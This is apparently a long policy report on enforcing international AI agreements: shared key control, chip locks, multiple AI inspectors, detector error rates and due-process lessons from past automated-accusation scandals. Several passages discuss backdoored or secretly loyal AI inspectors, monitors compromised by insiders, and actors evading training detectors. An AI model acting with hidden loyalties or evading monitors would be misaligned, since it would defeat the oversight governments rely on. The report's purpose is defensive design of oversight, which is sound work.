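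Auditors disagree about how much they can learn from a model's answers alone. In January 2026, Forethought judged that testing those answers could probably catch a secret loyalty, though perhaps not in more capable models. *AI Integrity* calls such tests inadequate even for basic backdoors. Both could be right if Forethought has in mind loyalties that influence many of a model's answers. An enforcement body should assume these tests are inadequate, because an attacker might need a backdoor to clear only one hidden project. The IAPS report recommends testing both a model's answers and its internal workings at every stage of training, when a change may be easier to trace to its cause.

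The people in charge should face the same restrictions as everyone else. The research agenda calls for "zero-trust" access to training, which means that rank alone never lets a person change a model. A chief executive would need the same approvals as a junior engineer, and their changes would be recorded in the same way. At an enforcement agency, the rule would have to cover the director and any minister who could give the director orders. Security staff would also need protection from dismissal, or an executive could replace anyone who refused to make an exception.

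IAPS wants US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security by trying to break in. The agencies have the skills, but other governments would remember what American intelligence did with UNSCOM, and might suspect the agencies of hiding some of the weaknesses they found so they could exploit them later. Such weaknesses would be harder to hide if a team from another member country repeated the tests.

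The agenda also recommends buying monitors from a different supplier than the systems they watch. If one company provided both, a single insider could compromise both an inspection system and the monitor meant to catch it. Requiring several systems to agree on each finding would add further protection. Either way, the enforcement body would have to check where each supplier's model came from, because two companies could sell products built on the same model, with the same hidden flaw.

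## Whether several parties can share control of enforcement

Even an AI inspector with no hidden flaw would give a lot of power to whoever controlled it. Multi-party control is meant to reduce that power by ensuring that no party can operate or redirect an enforcement system alone. Engineers already use some of the parts it would need. But every design has to deal with the fact that making abuse harder usually makes justified enforcement harder too.

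### Separating the four functions

The simplest design gives detecting, judging, deciding and disabling to different bodies. In the opening example, a technical agency might report the twenty thousand chips, a panel with its own staff and AI might judge whether the run was forbidden, and a council of governments might decide whether to shut it down. A fourth body would run the equipment that switches chips off, and that equipment would accept only orders signed by both the panel and the council. The agency's director could not shut down a critic's data center by inventing a violation, because the panel and the council would both have to sign the order.

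Governments could share most of this control through ordinary laws, but many proposals leave open whether they would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four list switches that disable chips, four require an authority's approval before training, and three of these do both. If one body held both powers, it could refuse a company permission to train a new model and then switch off the chips running the company's existing models.

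Dividing control among several bodies achieves little if they all rely on the same evidence. A panel that saw only the agency's summary would have no basis for disagreeing, so it would need the raw chip records. Dividing control also achieves little if one member acting alone can attack a site, as the MIRI draft allows.

### Keys that only work together

Cryptography can make a shared decision harder to bypass. A digital signature lets a chip check that an order came from whoever holds a certain secret key. In a threshold scheme, several people hold shares of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign an order.

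One way to divide a key relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many pass through any two. Suppose the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and five people each know a different point on the curve. Any three can work out the key, but two can't. Newer schemes let the holders sign together without assembling the key in one place, where somebody could steal it.

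Now suppose five institutions hold shares of the key for disabling data centers, and three must agree. If each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if a single institution held the key. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five corrupt holders.

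Holders may also be unreachable, or refuse to approve a justified shutdown. If each does so with a probability of 20 percent, there is a 5.8 percent chance that fewer than three will sign. Changing the number of signatures changes both risks:

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance that corrupt holders could act | Chance that a justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
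| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

An agreement could require different numbers of signatures for different actions. Two might be enough to send inspectors, who can leave if they find nothing, while permanently disabling chips might take four.

The risks also add up over time. If governments appointed five new holders every year for twenty years, the chance of a corrupt majority in at least one of those years would be about 16 percent. Requiring four signatures would keep the chance that corrupt holders had enough signatures to act below 1 percent, but a quarter of justified actions would then fail. Shared keys are therefore a better safeguard for a short halt than for one lasting decades.

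The assumption of independence matters more than the exact percentages. Suppose all five holders ask the same AI model whether an order is justified, and the model has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. Whoever controls the model can mislead all five at once, so the chance of misuse is back to at least 10 percent. Moving two holders to another model wouldn't help, because the other three could still approve any order. If two holders used one supplier, two used a second and the fifth used a third, an attacker would have to compromise two suppliers. If each supplier had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of this would be 2.8 percent, leaving aside corruption among the holders themselves.

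Threshold signatures are the most mature part of these designs, and companies already use them to protect cryptocurrency. Researchers are adapting them to resist quantum computers, which could eventually forge many of today's signatures. *LaTSEC* (2026) presents a quantum-resistant scheme that also identifies a party whose misbehavior makes a signing attempt fail. This would make it harder for a party to sabotage a decision while claiming to support it.

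Using such keys to control AI training is much less advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to sign before a training run can begin, and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four readiness levels. Its designers haven't yet decided who should hold the keys or what should happen when a holder doesn't answer.

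### Chips that need several governments' approval

The most detailed proposal for shared control of hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could prove that a training run had stayed under a compute limit without revealing its details. It could also block forbidden work. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

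The guarantee processor could be set to accept new rules only from particular parties, ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, suggested that several parties jointly sign updates. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, so choosing the key-holders is also a decision about who governs.

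Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would give the keys to a small set of major states or blocs and require all of them to sign any change to the rules. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force the leading country to share its technology. Requiring every signature would be slower than a majority vote, and the rules could be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant state would accept. Smaller countries might share one vote as a bloc.

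Rival governments would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. A backdoor in only one processor would therefore be of little use. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the devices too, as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding.

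Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices to catch tampering at the factory. If they tested one in a thousand and an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one altered device. If the attacker had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10 percent. A secret training run would need many altered chips, but one might be enough to steal a model, so sampling would protect much less well against theft than against secret training.

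Most of this has yet to be built. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed them, along with built-in off-switches, as needing research and development. Nvidia designed the H100's existing security features for customers sharing a cloud computer, and Ansari notes that these features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

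*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could remove it more easily.

An agreement made soon would therefore need simpler forms of joint custody, such as posting guards from both sides at the same site and giving them joint control of its power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could probably confirm, without going inside, that a data center was not getting enough electricity for a large training run. Cutting the power would also stop any other computing there, so essential systems, such as a hospital's records, should be housed elsewhere.

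### When permission expires

An expiry date can limit either the enforcers or the people they regulate. An agency's authority might lapse unless governments renewed it, or a chip might stop working unless the key-holders renewed its license, as in Buterin's pause button.

FlexHEGs could work similarly. A set of rules might last three months, after which devices without new rules would lock. Owners could not avoid a stricter rule by declining to install it, but any state with a veto could threaten to let everyone's chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case, in which a state secretly learns to bypass the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Shared control would then help that state get far ahead.

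One remedy is to let a majority of the key-holders extend the old rules while they negotiate. But a small group could abuse extensions by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centers. The devices there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that a state could not approve two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research.

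A more promising remedy is a permanent "baseline" set of rules that takes over when the current ones expire. Small computations and models already judged safe would keep running, while frontier development would stop. A deadlock would delay new models without shutting down ordinary services, so parties would have less leverage from threatening not to sign. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early devices.

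They also discuss a design in which a license from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. This would protect a country with an ally among those states from wrongful shutdowns, but it would also prevent justified ones.

The enforcers' powers should probably expire unless renewed, as emergency rule changes do in the MIRI draft. If special powers to search and disable expired while baseline limits on chips stayed in place, governments would have to keep justifying the powers, but a failure to renew them would not release all the world's accumulated compute at once.

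### Several AI inspectors

An enforcement body could also require separately built AI systems to agree before it treated a site as suspect. Even if nobody has tampered with these AI inspectors, they will sometimes disagree about ambiguous records, so the body needs a rule for those cases. Two guarantee processors, by contrast, should give the same output if they follow the same specification, so any difference between them is a warning.

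Suppose every AI inspector misses 19 percent of violations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the British tests, and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. Suppose also that the inspectors make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for flagging a site | Violations missed | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 19% | 5% |
| Both of two must agree | 34% | 0.25% |
| Either of two is enough | 4% | 10% |
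| Two of three must agree | 9% | 0.7% |

Requiring every inspector to agree protects innocent companies but lets many more violations through. Requiring two out of three to agree produces fewer false accusations and fewer missed violations than a single inspector, provided the inspectors' mistakes are independent. They probably would not be, because companies train their models on similar data by similar methods. A company hiding a forbidden run could also practice until its records fooled all three.

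The body could test whether the inspectors tend to miss the same violations by giving them files with known violations. If three inspectors each miss 19 percent of the files and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same file about 0.7 percent of the time. A much higher rate would mean they share blind spots, so adding another similar model would not help much. Anyone can already send the same file to models from several companies, so the difficult part is finding models that fail in different ways.

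### Chemical inspections, vetoes and dual keys

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country. The treaty's Executive Council has 41 elected members, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. It can stop the inspection only if three quarters of them (31) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The challenge inspections in the MIRI draft are modeled on this treaty's, but a single objection in the draft's council would be enough to prevent a visit.

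Yet no country is publicly known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that asks for an inspection risks a similar request in return, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. FDD adds that the organization's director-general cannot investigate a suspicious site unless its governing bodies request it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. An AI agreement could make inspections easier to use by choosing some sites at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

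The UN Security Council veto has the opposite problem, because governments do use it. Any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an investigation that had blamed Syrian government forces for chemical attacks. The following June, the members of the chemical weapons organization got around the veto by voting, with a two-thirds majority, to create their own team to identify the attackers, as The Moscow Times (2018) reports.

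Russia later lost its seat on the organization's Executive Council. But FDD (2024) accused it of using banned riot-control agents against Ukrainians, and urged the other members to suspend Russia's privileges if it did not comply within 90 days. An international body in which no member has a veto may be able to investigate a great power but still be unable to make it comply.

An AI agreement could therefore allow vetoes over the use of force but not over detecting and judging violations. The United States and China might resist even this, since a finding that one of them had broken the agreement could give the other an excuse to attack.

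Dual-key nuclear weapons are a precedent for shared control. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, and a British and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one. Neither country ever used the missiles, but this is only weak evidence that the two-key system worked, because neither seems to have wanted to use them.

Elsewhere in Europe, American custody was looser. A few American guards protected allied aircraft that stood ready with American nuclear bombs, and members of Congress who visited in 1960 worried that a host country could take the weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the installation of electronic locks that opened only with a code. Joint custody of AI chips would also need more than a few guards and a signed agreement. Even if the chips had locks, a host that seized a data center might have months to try to defeat them.

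### Collusion, seizure and withdrawal

Five key-holders offer little protection if three of them are close allies who vote together. Choosing rivals reduces this risk but makes deadlock more likely. Even rivals sometimes share interests. The American and Chinese governments, for example, might both want to keep advanced AI from other countries or hide their own violations from the public. An agreement could give some keys to a group of smaller countries and an independent court, and require every order to be published after a fixed delay. This would make collusion harder to arrange and hide.

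A country that hosts a data center controls the building, the roads and usually the staff. To use an ordinary off-switch, other countries would have to get a signal to the site, and the host could block it. If the chips instead needed licenses that expire, a host that seized the building could not keep them running for long without getting new permission or defeating the locks. Ansari thinks that a government laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be too expensive. A flaw introduced during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger because it could affect all of them.

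Scher and colleagues mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The arrangement would need to keep the host from using the chips itself and protect it from pressure by stronger countries. A small country might find it hard to refuse an American or Chinese demand for access.

If chips accepted only jointly approved rules, a country could not unlock its chips by leaving the agreement. It would need new ones, which would be hard to make because few companies control the supply chain. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Dependence on so few suppliers would slow a withdrawal, but it would also give those companies and their governments more leverage over everyone else.

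Chip companies might also be able to block shared controls, even if no treaty gave them that power. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with a security feature called Secure Boot run only firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) signed by their manufacturer. Governments that tried to add shared controls to existing Nvidia chips would probably need Nvidia's signature as well as their own, and the US government might be able to order Nvidia to withhold it. New devices could avoid this problem by including the agreed governments' keys from the start, provided several countries oversaw production.

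Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to the country, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first country to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating pays only when

W × (1 − c) × p > 1

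If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, a country needs more than a 74 percent chance of winning before cheating is worthwhile. If W is 2, it needs only a 56 percent chance. The agreement is therefore much more fragile if governments badly want to dominate each other.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement under which countries only verify each other's conduct would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce automatically. If one country cheated, the others could respond immediately, without first having to unlock their own chips. A verification agreement would also avoid creating a new means of controlling chips that someone could abuse. But if it collapsed, every country would have large numbers of unrestricted chips to race with. Automatic limits make more sense if even a short violation could be catastrophic, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in 2025. Faster AI research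 strengthens the case for automatic limits, because a cheater could do more before others responded.

### What a trial could show

Governments could test shared control on a few hundred chips before relying on it in a treaty. Institutions in five countries would hold the keys, and the organizers would send them a mixture of justified and unjustified shutdown orders. If each institution approved 10 percent of the unjustified orders and their mistakes were independent, three or more would approve the same order in only two or three of every 300 unjustified orders. If this happened 15 times in 300, the institutions would probably be copying each other or relying on the same flawed evidence.

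The organizers could also make a key-holder unreachable, let a license expire, and have the host try to keep the chips running without permission. They should check that ordinary services continue during a deadlock, and measure how long the holders take to reach a decision. Taking three weeks to collect three signatures would let many forbidden training runs finish, but taking only ten minutes would leave the holders little time to read the evidence and the accused company no time to answer it.

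A trial could reveal broken equipment and careless approvals, but not how a government would behave if it believed a rival was weeks away from a decisive lead. Until there is evidence about that, giving the key-holders reversible powers, such as ordering an inspection or a short pause, would be safer than giving them the power to destroy chips.

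## Whether those accused by an automated system could contest the finding

Even an inspection or a short pause harms a company that has done nothing wrong, and an automated system could wrongly accuse many companies. Few projects are likely to break the limits, and when violations are rare enough, even an accurate detector flags more innocent projects than guilty ones.

### Why most accusations could be wrong

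Suppose an enforcement body screens 10,000 projects, of which 10 break the rules. Its detector catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent projects. It would flag about 10 violators and about 100 innocent projects, so about 91 percent of the accusations would be false. An official who knew only that the detector caught 95 percent of violations might assume that nearly all the accusations were true.

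The body could instead accuse only the projects that failed a second, equally accurate check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes:

| Checks a project must fail | True accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 100 | 91% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9 | 50 | 85% |

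If the system deterred violations, a larger share of its accusations would be false, because fewer projects would be breaking the rules. If only one project in 10,000 broke them, about 99 percent of accusations based on one check would be false, as would about half of those confirmed by a second, independent check.

### How accurate the detectors are

Writers on AI governance often cite a figure of 95 percent for classifying AI work. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tried to tell different kinds of neural network apart. All 3,430 jobs in its data, which came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), were AI training, so the classifier had no chance to mistake other work for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) nevertheless uses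 the figure to argue that cloud companies could tell what their customers are running, and Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training.

Newer studies do test this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses Nvidia chips' readings of their own power, temperature and activity. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. At those rates, the enforcement body in the example would make about 306 false accusations and 10 true ones. The operator could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for a flag, but the classifier would then miss more violations. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers.

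In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables so they did not have to trust the chip's own readings. They distinguished training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, but on only one chip.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data center. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each five-minute reading. With 288 readings a day, an innocent site would have about a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm each day if the errors were independent. The paper therefore combined each site's readings into a single test. Over a day, this test wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 innocent sites and still detected 87 percent of the training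 runs that were hardest to detect. If there were 10,000 innocent sites and 10 sites with such training runs, those rates would mean about 15 false accusations and 9 true ones.

This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to real data centers. Kimpson and colleagues note that some innocent work, such as answering queries in large batches, can have the same regular rhythm as training. A site that did this every night could fail the test each time, and more readings would only make the enforcers more confident in the false result.

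These detectors also detect training in general, much of which would be legal, so a university training a small permitted model could set them off. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for detecting forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that most realistic definitions of such research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing.

### Michigan's fraud detector

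Governments have already used automated systems to accuse large numbers of people. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people had committed fraud. According to Justia's summary of a lawsuit over the system, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS compared people's claims with records from employers and government agencies. If someone earned wages during a quarter but reported no income for at least one week of it, MiDAS automatically found fraud. A person who lost a job halfway through the quarter could meet this test without having lied.

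MiDAS sent the accused an online questionnaire that gave no reason for the suspicion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, some of these questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used, and others were never sent. The system treated anyone who did not answer within ten days as having lied on purpose, so the accused had to prove their innocence, sometimes without knowing they had been accused.

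Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, Michigan Public (2017) reports. Findings that involved staff were reversed less often, but the rate was still high. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed so far that year, and Government Technology reports that people had played some part in those cases.

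Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total. The judges who heard the appeals noticed problems with the system's data, and local reporters found innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In April 2016 the state's auditor general said the agency should explain its accusations better (FOX 17, 2016, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*). The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

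### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, accused people based on their average income. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year, including those when they had no job.

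The government then demanded repayment unless the person could show the calculation was wrong. Some of the alleged debts dated back to 2010, so people might need five-year-old payslips. In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the lawyer Joel Townsend says the scheme effectively moved the burden of proof from the government to the people it accused.

Many people successfully challenged their debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the scheme continued. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many tribunal decisions against averaging. Each decision applied to only one person, and the government kept using the method on everyone else. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept basing debts solely on averages until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the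 scheme unlawful that year. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that officials had ignored warnings about whether the scheme was legal. A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

If an AI enforcement body treated each successful appeal as an isolated error, one company might prove that its nightly batch of queries was innocent while the detector kept flagging other companies with the same pattern. A successful appeal should therefore oblige the body to review every similar case.

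### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

People made more of the decisions in the Dutch scandal. The tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications officials should check, and the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also stopped childcare payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. Parents then had to produce documents showing they had followed the rules, and a small mistake could mean repaying a whole year's allowance.

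The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traces some of this to the design of the law. Ministers had rejected a clause allowing exceptions for hardship because exceptions would slow down an authority that was supposed to work like a machine. The authority also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. An AI enforcement body whose budget depended on finding violations would have a similar reason to find too many.

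Dutch courts upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had reported in August 2017 on the treatment of a few hundred families, but the responsible minister at first saw this as an isolated case. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Five years later, according to Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026), the tax office was still refusing to release documents explaining why it had accused parents.

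A large AI company could defend itself much better than these parents could, but a university laboratory, a small country or a researcher accused under a ban on certain research might not. The governments in these cases could repay the money they had taken, whereas nobody can undo an airstrike on a data center.

### What a fair procedure requires

Lawyers call the protections that people should have before the state punishes them due process. For an automated accusation, it has six parts:

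- Notice, which tells the accused what they may have done, where and when, and reaches them in time to answer.
- Reasons that are specific enough to dispute. The company in the opening example would need to know which chips looked suspicious and during which hours, because it could not argue with a probability score.
- Access to the evidence, including anything that points to innocence.
- A decision by someone who did not make the accusation and does not gain from upholding it.
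- An appeal to somebody who can examine both the facts and the detector.
- A remedy that ends the punishment, corrects the record and repays the loss.

The law professor Danielle Citron applied these ideas to government software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron argued that programmers were making new rules without the usual public debate. In Colorado, for example, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron recommended that such systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision, and that officials hearing an appeal explain how much they relied on the computer.

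American courts decide how much procedure someone deserves by weighing what the person could lose, how much another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Having an expert examine the software may look too expensive for one person's case. Citron replies that the same error may affect thousands of people, so courts should count the benefit to all of them. Her argument applies strongly to an enforcement system in which copies of one AI model judge every site.

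An audit trail would be less informative for a modern AI model than for the software Citron studied. A programmer can read a rule about weekly income and see that it is wrong, but an AI model's explanation of its finding can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached it. The accused should therefore be able to request the name-swapping test that auditors would use to look for bias, and to have the model judge the records again with the company's explanation added.

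European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban stress how much such a right depends on the procedure that comes with it. People accused by MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, could also appeal, but this was little use to those who never received the accusation.

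### Kadi and the UN's secret evidence

International bodies have also punished people without telling them why. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his money. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze because the authorities had given Kadi neither the evidence nor the reasons, as his law firm Carter-Ruck (2013) explains. But the court left the freeze in place for three months so that the authorities could correct the procedure before Kadi moved the money.

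The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on its own list. He won again. The European Commission's only evidence was the summary, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) held that this was not enough. When someone challenges an accusation, the authorities have to show that it is well founded, without requiring the accused to disprove it.

The ruling would matter to any government that closed a data center because an international agency told it to. If the agency passed on only its AI's conclusion, the government could not defend the closure in court. The agency would also have to pass on the evidence, at least to the judges.

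In *Kadi II*, the European Court of Justice accepted that some evidence must stay secret. Judges can examine it themselves, decide whether a summary would let the accused respond, and give less weight to evidence the accused could not answer. An American court was less demanding and upheld a separate US freeze on Kadi's assets based on classified material he never saw, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

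During Kadi's case, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Previously, any committee member could block a removal. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, they come off the list within 60 days of the committee considering the recommendation, unless every member votes against removal or one refers the case to the full Security Council. The committee removed Kadi after such a review in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

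An AI agreement could copy this default. A closed site would reopen when an independent reviewer recommended it, unless every member of the governing council voted to keep it closed. This would protect a small country from one powerful enemy, though not from the United States and China acting together. But the Ombudsperson cannot force governments to hand over secret evidence. A review also normally takes at least six months, and an AI company might not survive being closed that long.

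### Evidence that would reveal secrets

An enforcement body would want to keep secret how its detector worked and who its sources were, such as an employee who had reported a hidden project. Rahman and Tajdari found that people who knew how their classifier worked could hide training from it much more often, until the researchers retrained it. Full disclosure to every accused company would therefore make the limits easier to break.

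But much of the evidence would be less sensitive than the intelligence in Kadi's case, because it would consist of the company's own chip records and power readings. The body could return these with the suspicious hours marked, without revealing how the detector chose them. The company's engineers could then look up which customers were using the chips. An independent expert could examine the detector in a secure room and report whether that kind of customer often set it off.

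Evidence from informants or hacked computers is harder to share. One option is to appoint a cleared advocate, a lawyer who is allowed to see secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the accused. Britain has used such "special advocates" since the 1990s, mostly in immigration and terrorism cases. They can point out that a source is unreliable or that a document supports another explanation. But after seeing the secret material, they generally need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person they represent.

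An advocate who could not discuss secret evidence with the accused would be at a serious disadvantage in a technical dispute. Suppose an informant reported seeing forbidden code on a company's servers on March 3. The code might belong to a customer, but the advocate could not ask the engineers whose it was. Britain's highest court addressed a similar problem in 2009, in a case about terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. It ruled that the suspects had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the government wanted to keep that information secret.

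An AI agreement could adopt the same minimum and impose no lasting penalty based on secret evidence unless the accused knew the substance of the allegation. Secret evidence might still be enough to send inspectors, who could look for evidence that the body could disclose. Some violators would escape punishment, but inspectors could make them stop if they found the forbidden work.

Rival governments would also have to agree on the judges and on which advocates could see secret evidence. The United States would be reluctant to show its intelligence to an advocate chosen by China, and China would distrust one approved by the United States. They could choose both advocates and judges from other countries before any dispute arose. Iran dismissed the IAEA's finding against it as political, and a country accused by an AI inspector could likewise dismiss a ruling by any panel its rivals had appointed.

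### Acting before the hearing ends

A fair hearing might take months, and a forbidden training run might finish before it ends. The law already lets officials act first in some urgent cases, as when American health officials seize spoiled food immediately and give the owner a hearing afterwards. Such an interim measure prevents harm while the case is pending, and it is much easier to defend if the authorities can reverse it.

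Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, H the harm a real violator would do during the hearing, and C the cost of pausing an innocent project. Pausing does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

After one check in the earlier example, p is about 9 percent, so H must be more than 10 times C. After two independent checks, p is about 90 percent, so H only has to be more than a ninth of C.

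The result depends heavily on how officials estimate H, which covers only the harm that could happen before the hearing ends. If they entered the harm from human extinction, they could justify pausing almost anyone. A training run slightly above the cap, with months left to go, would probably do no harm in three days. A model that was already helping to build its successor might be much more urgent. Officials should have to explain what they think a particular project could do before the hearing, instead of citing the dangers of AI in general.

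A pause costs relatively little if the site is training a model, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved copy. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, idling 20,000 of them for three days would waste about $2.9 million. But if the company in the opening example is telling the truth, a pause would cut off its customers, perhaps including hospitals. Inspectors could instead restrict the traffic between groups of servers, since large training runs usually need that traffic much more than serving customers does. They would have to test this beforehand to make sure customers' services kept working.

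Deleting a model, arresting its developers or bombing the site should require much stronger evidence than a pause does. If governments attacked every site that failed two independent checks, about one in ten of the sites they hit would be innocent. Even publishing an accusation could do permanent damage by ruining a company or giving a rival state an excuse to attack. The body could keep the accused's name secret during a short pause and publish it afterwards with the result, so that secrecy did not protect the enforcers for long.

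Enforcers need some way to impose reversible measures on a site. A government that refuses to admit inspectors could also ignore an order to pause. Expiring chip licenses would make a pause harder to ignore, and the key-holders could renew them if the accusation proved false. Without such licenses, the enforcers might have to choose between attacking and waiting, so these built-in locks could spare the accused an attack even though they also put them at risk.

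### Deadlines and compensation

A temporary measure, such as a pause on a company's AI development, can become permanent if nobody is required to decide the case. A deadline would help only if missing it counted against the enforcers. MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, instead put the deadline on the accused and treated ten days without a reply as guilt. An AI agreement might end a pause after 72 hours unless an independent panel found enough evidence to extend it. Any time the accused company spent withholding its records would not count toward the 72 hours.

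The panels would also need time to read the evidence. If five panels each took three days to decide a case, they would need 66 days for the 110 accusations that a single check produces, but only 6 days for the 10 or so that remain after a second independent check. The body should therefore do the second check before pausing anyone, except in the most urgent cases. Otherwise the panels would either miss their deadlines or approve extensions without reading the files. Amodei's proposal to give the accused an AI as capable as the government's could also help a small company prepare its answer in time.

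Compensation is the last safeguard, and governments have found it hard to pay the right people. The Netherlands promised each victim at least €30,000, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 recipients had not been victims, which implies that at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Other parents waited years for their money. Michigan's settlement was much narrower, and a 2019 court ruling had reduced how many people could claim.

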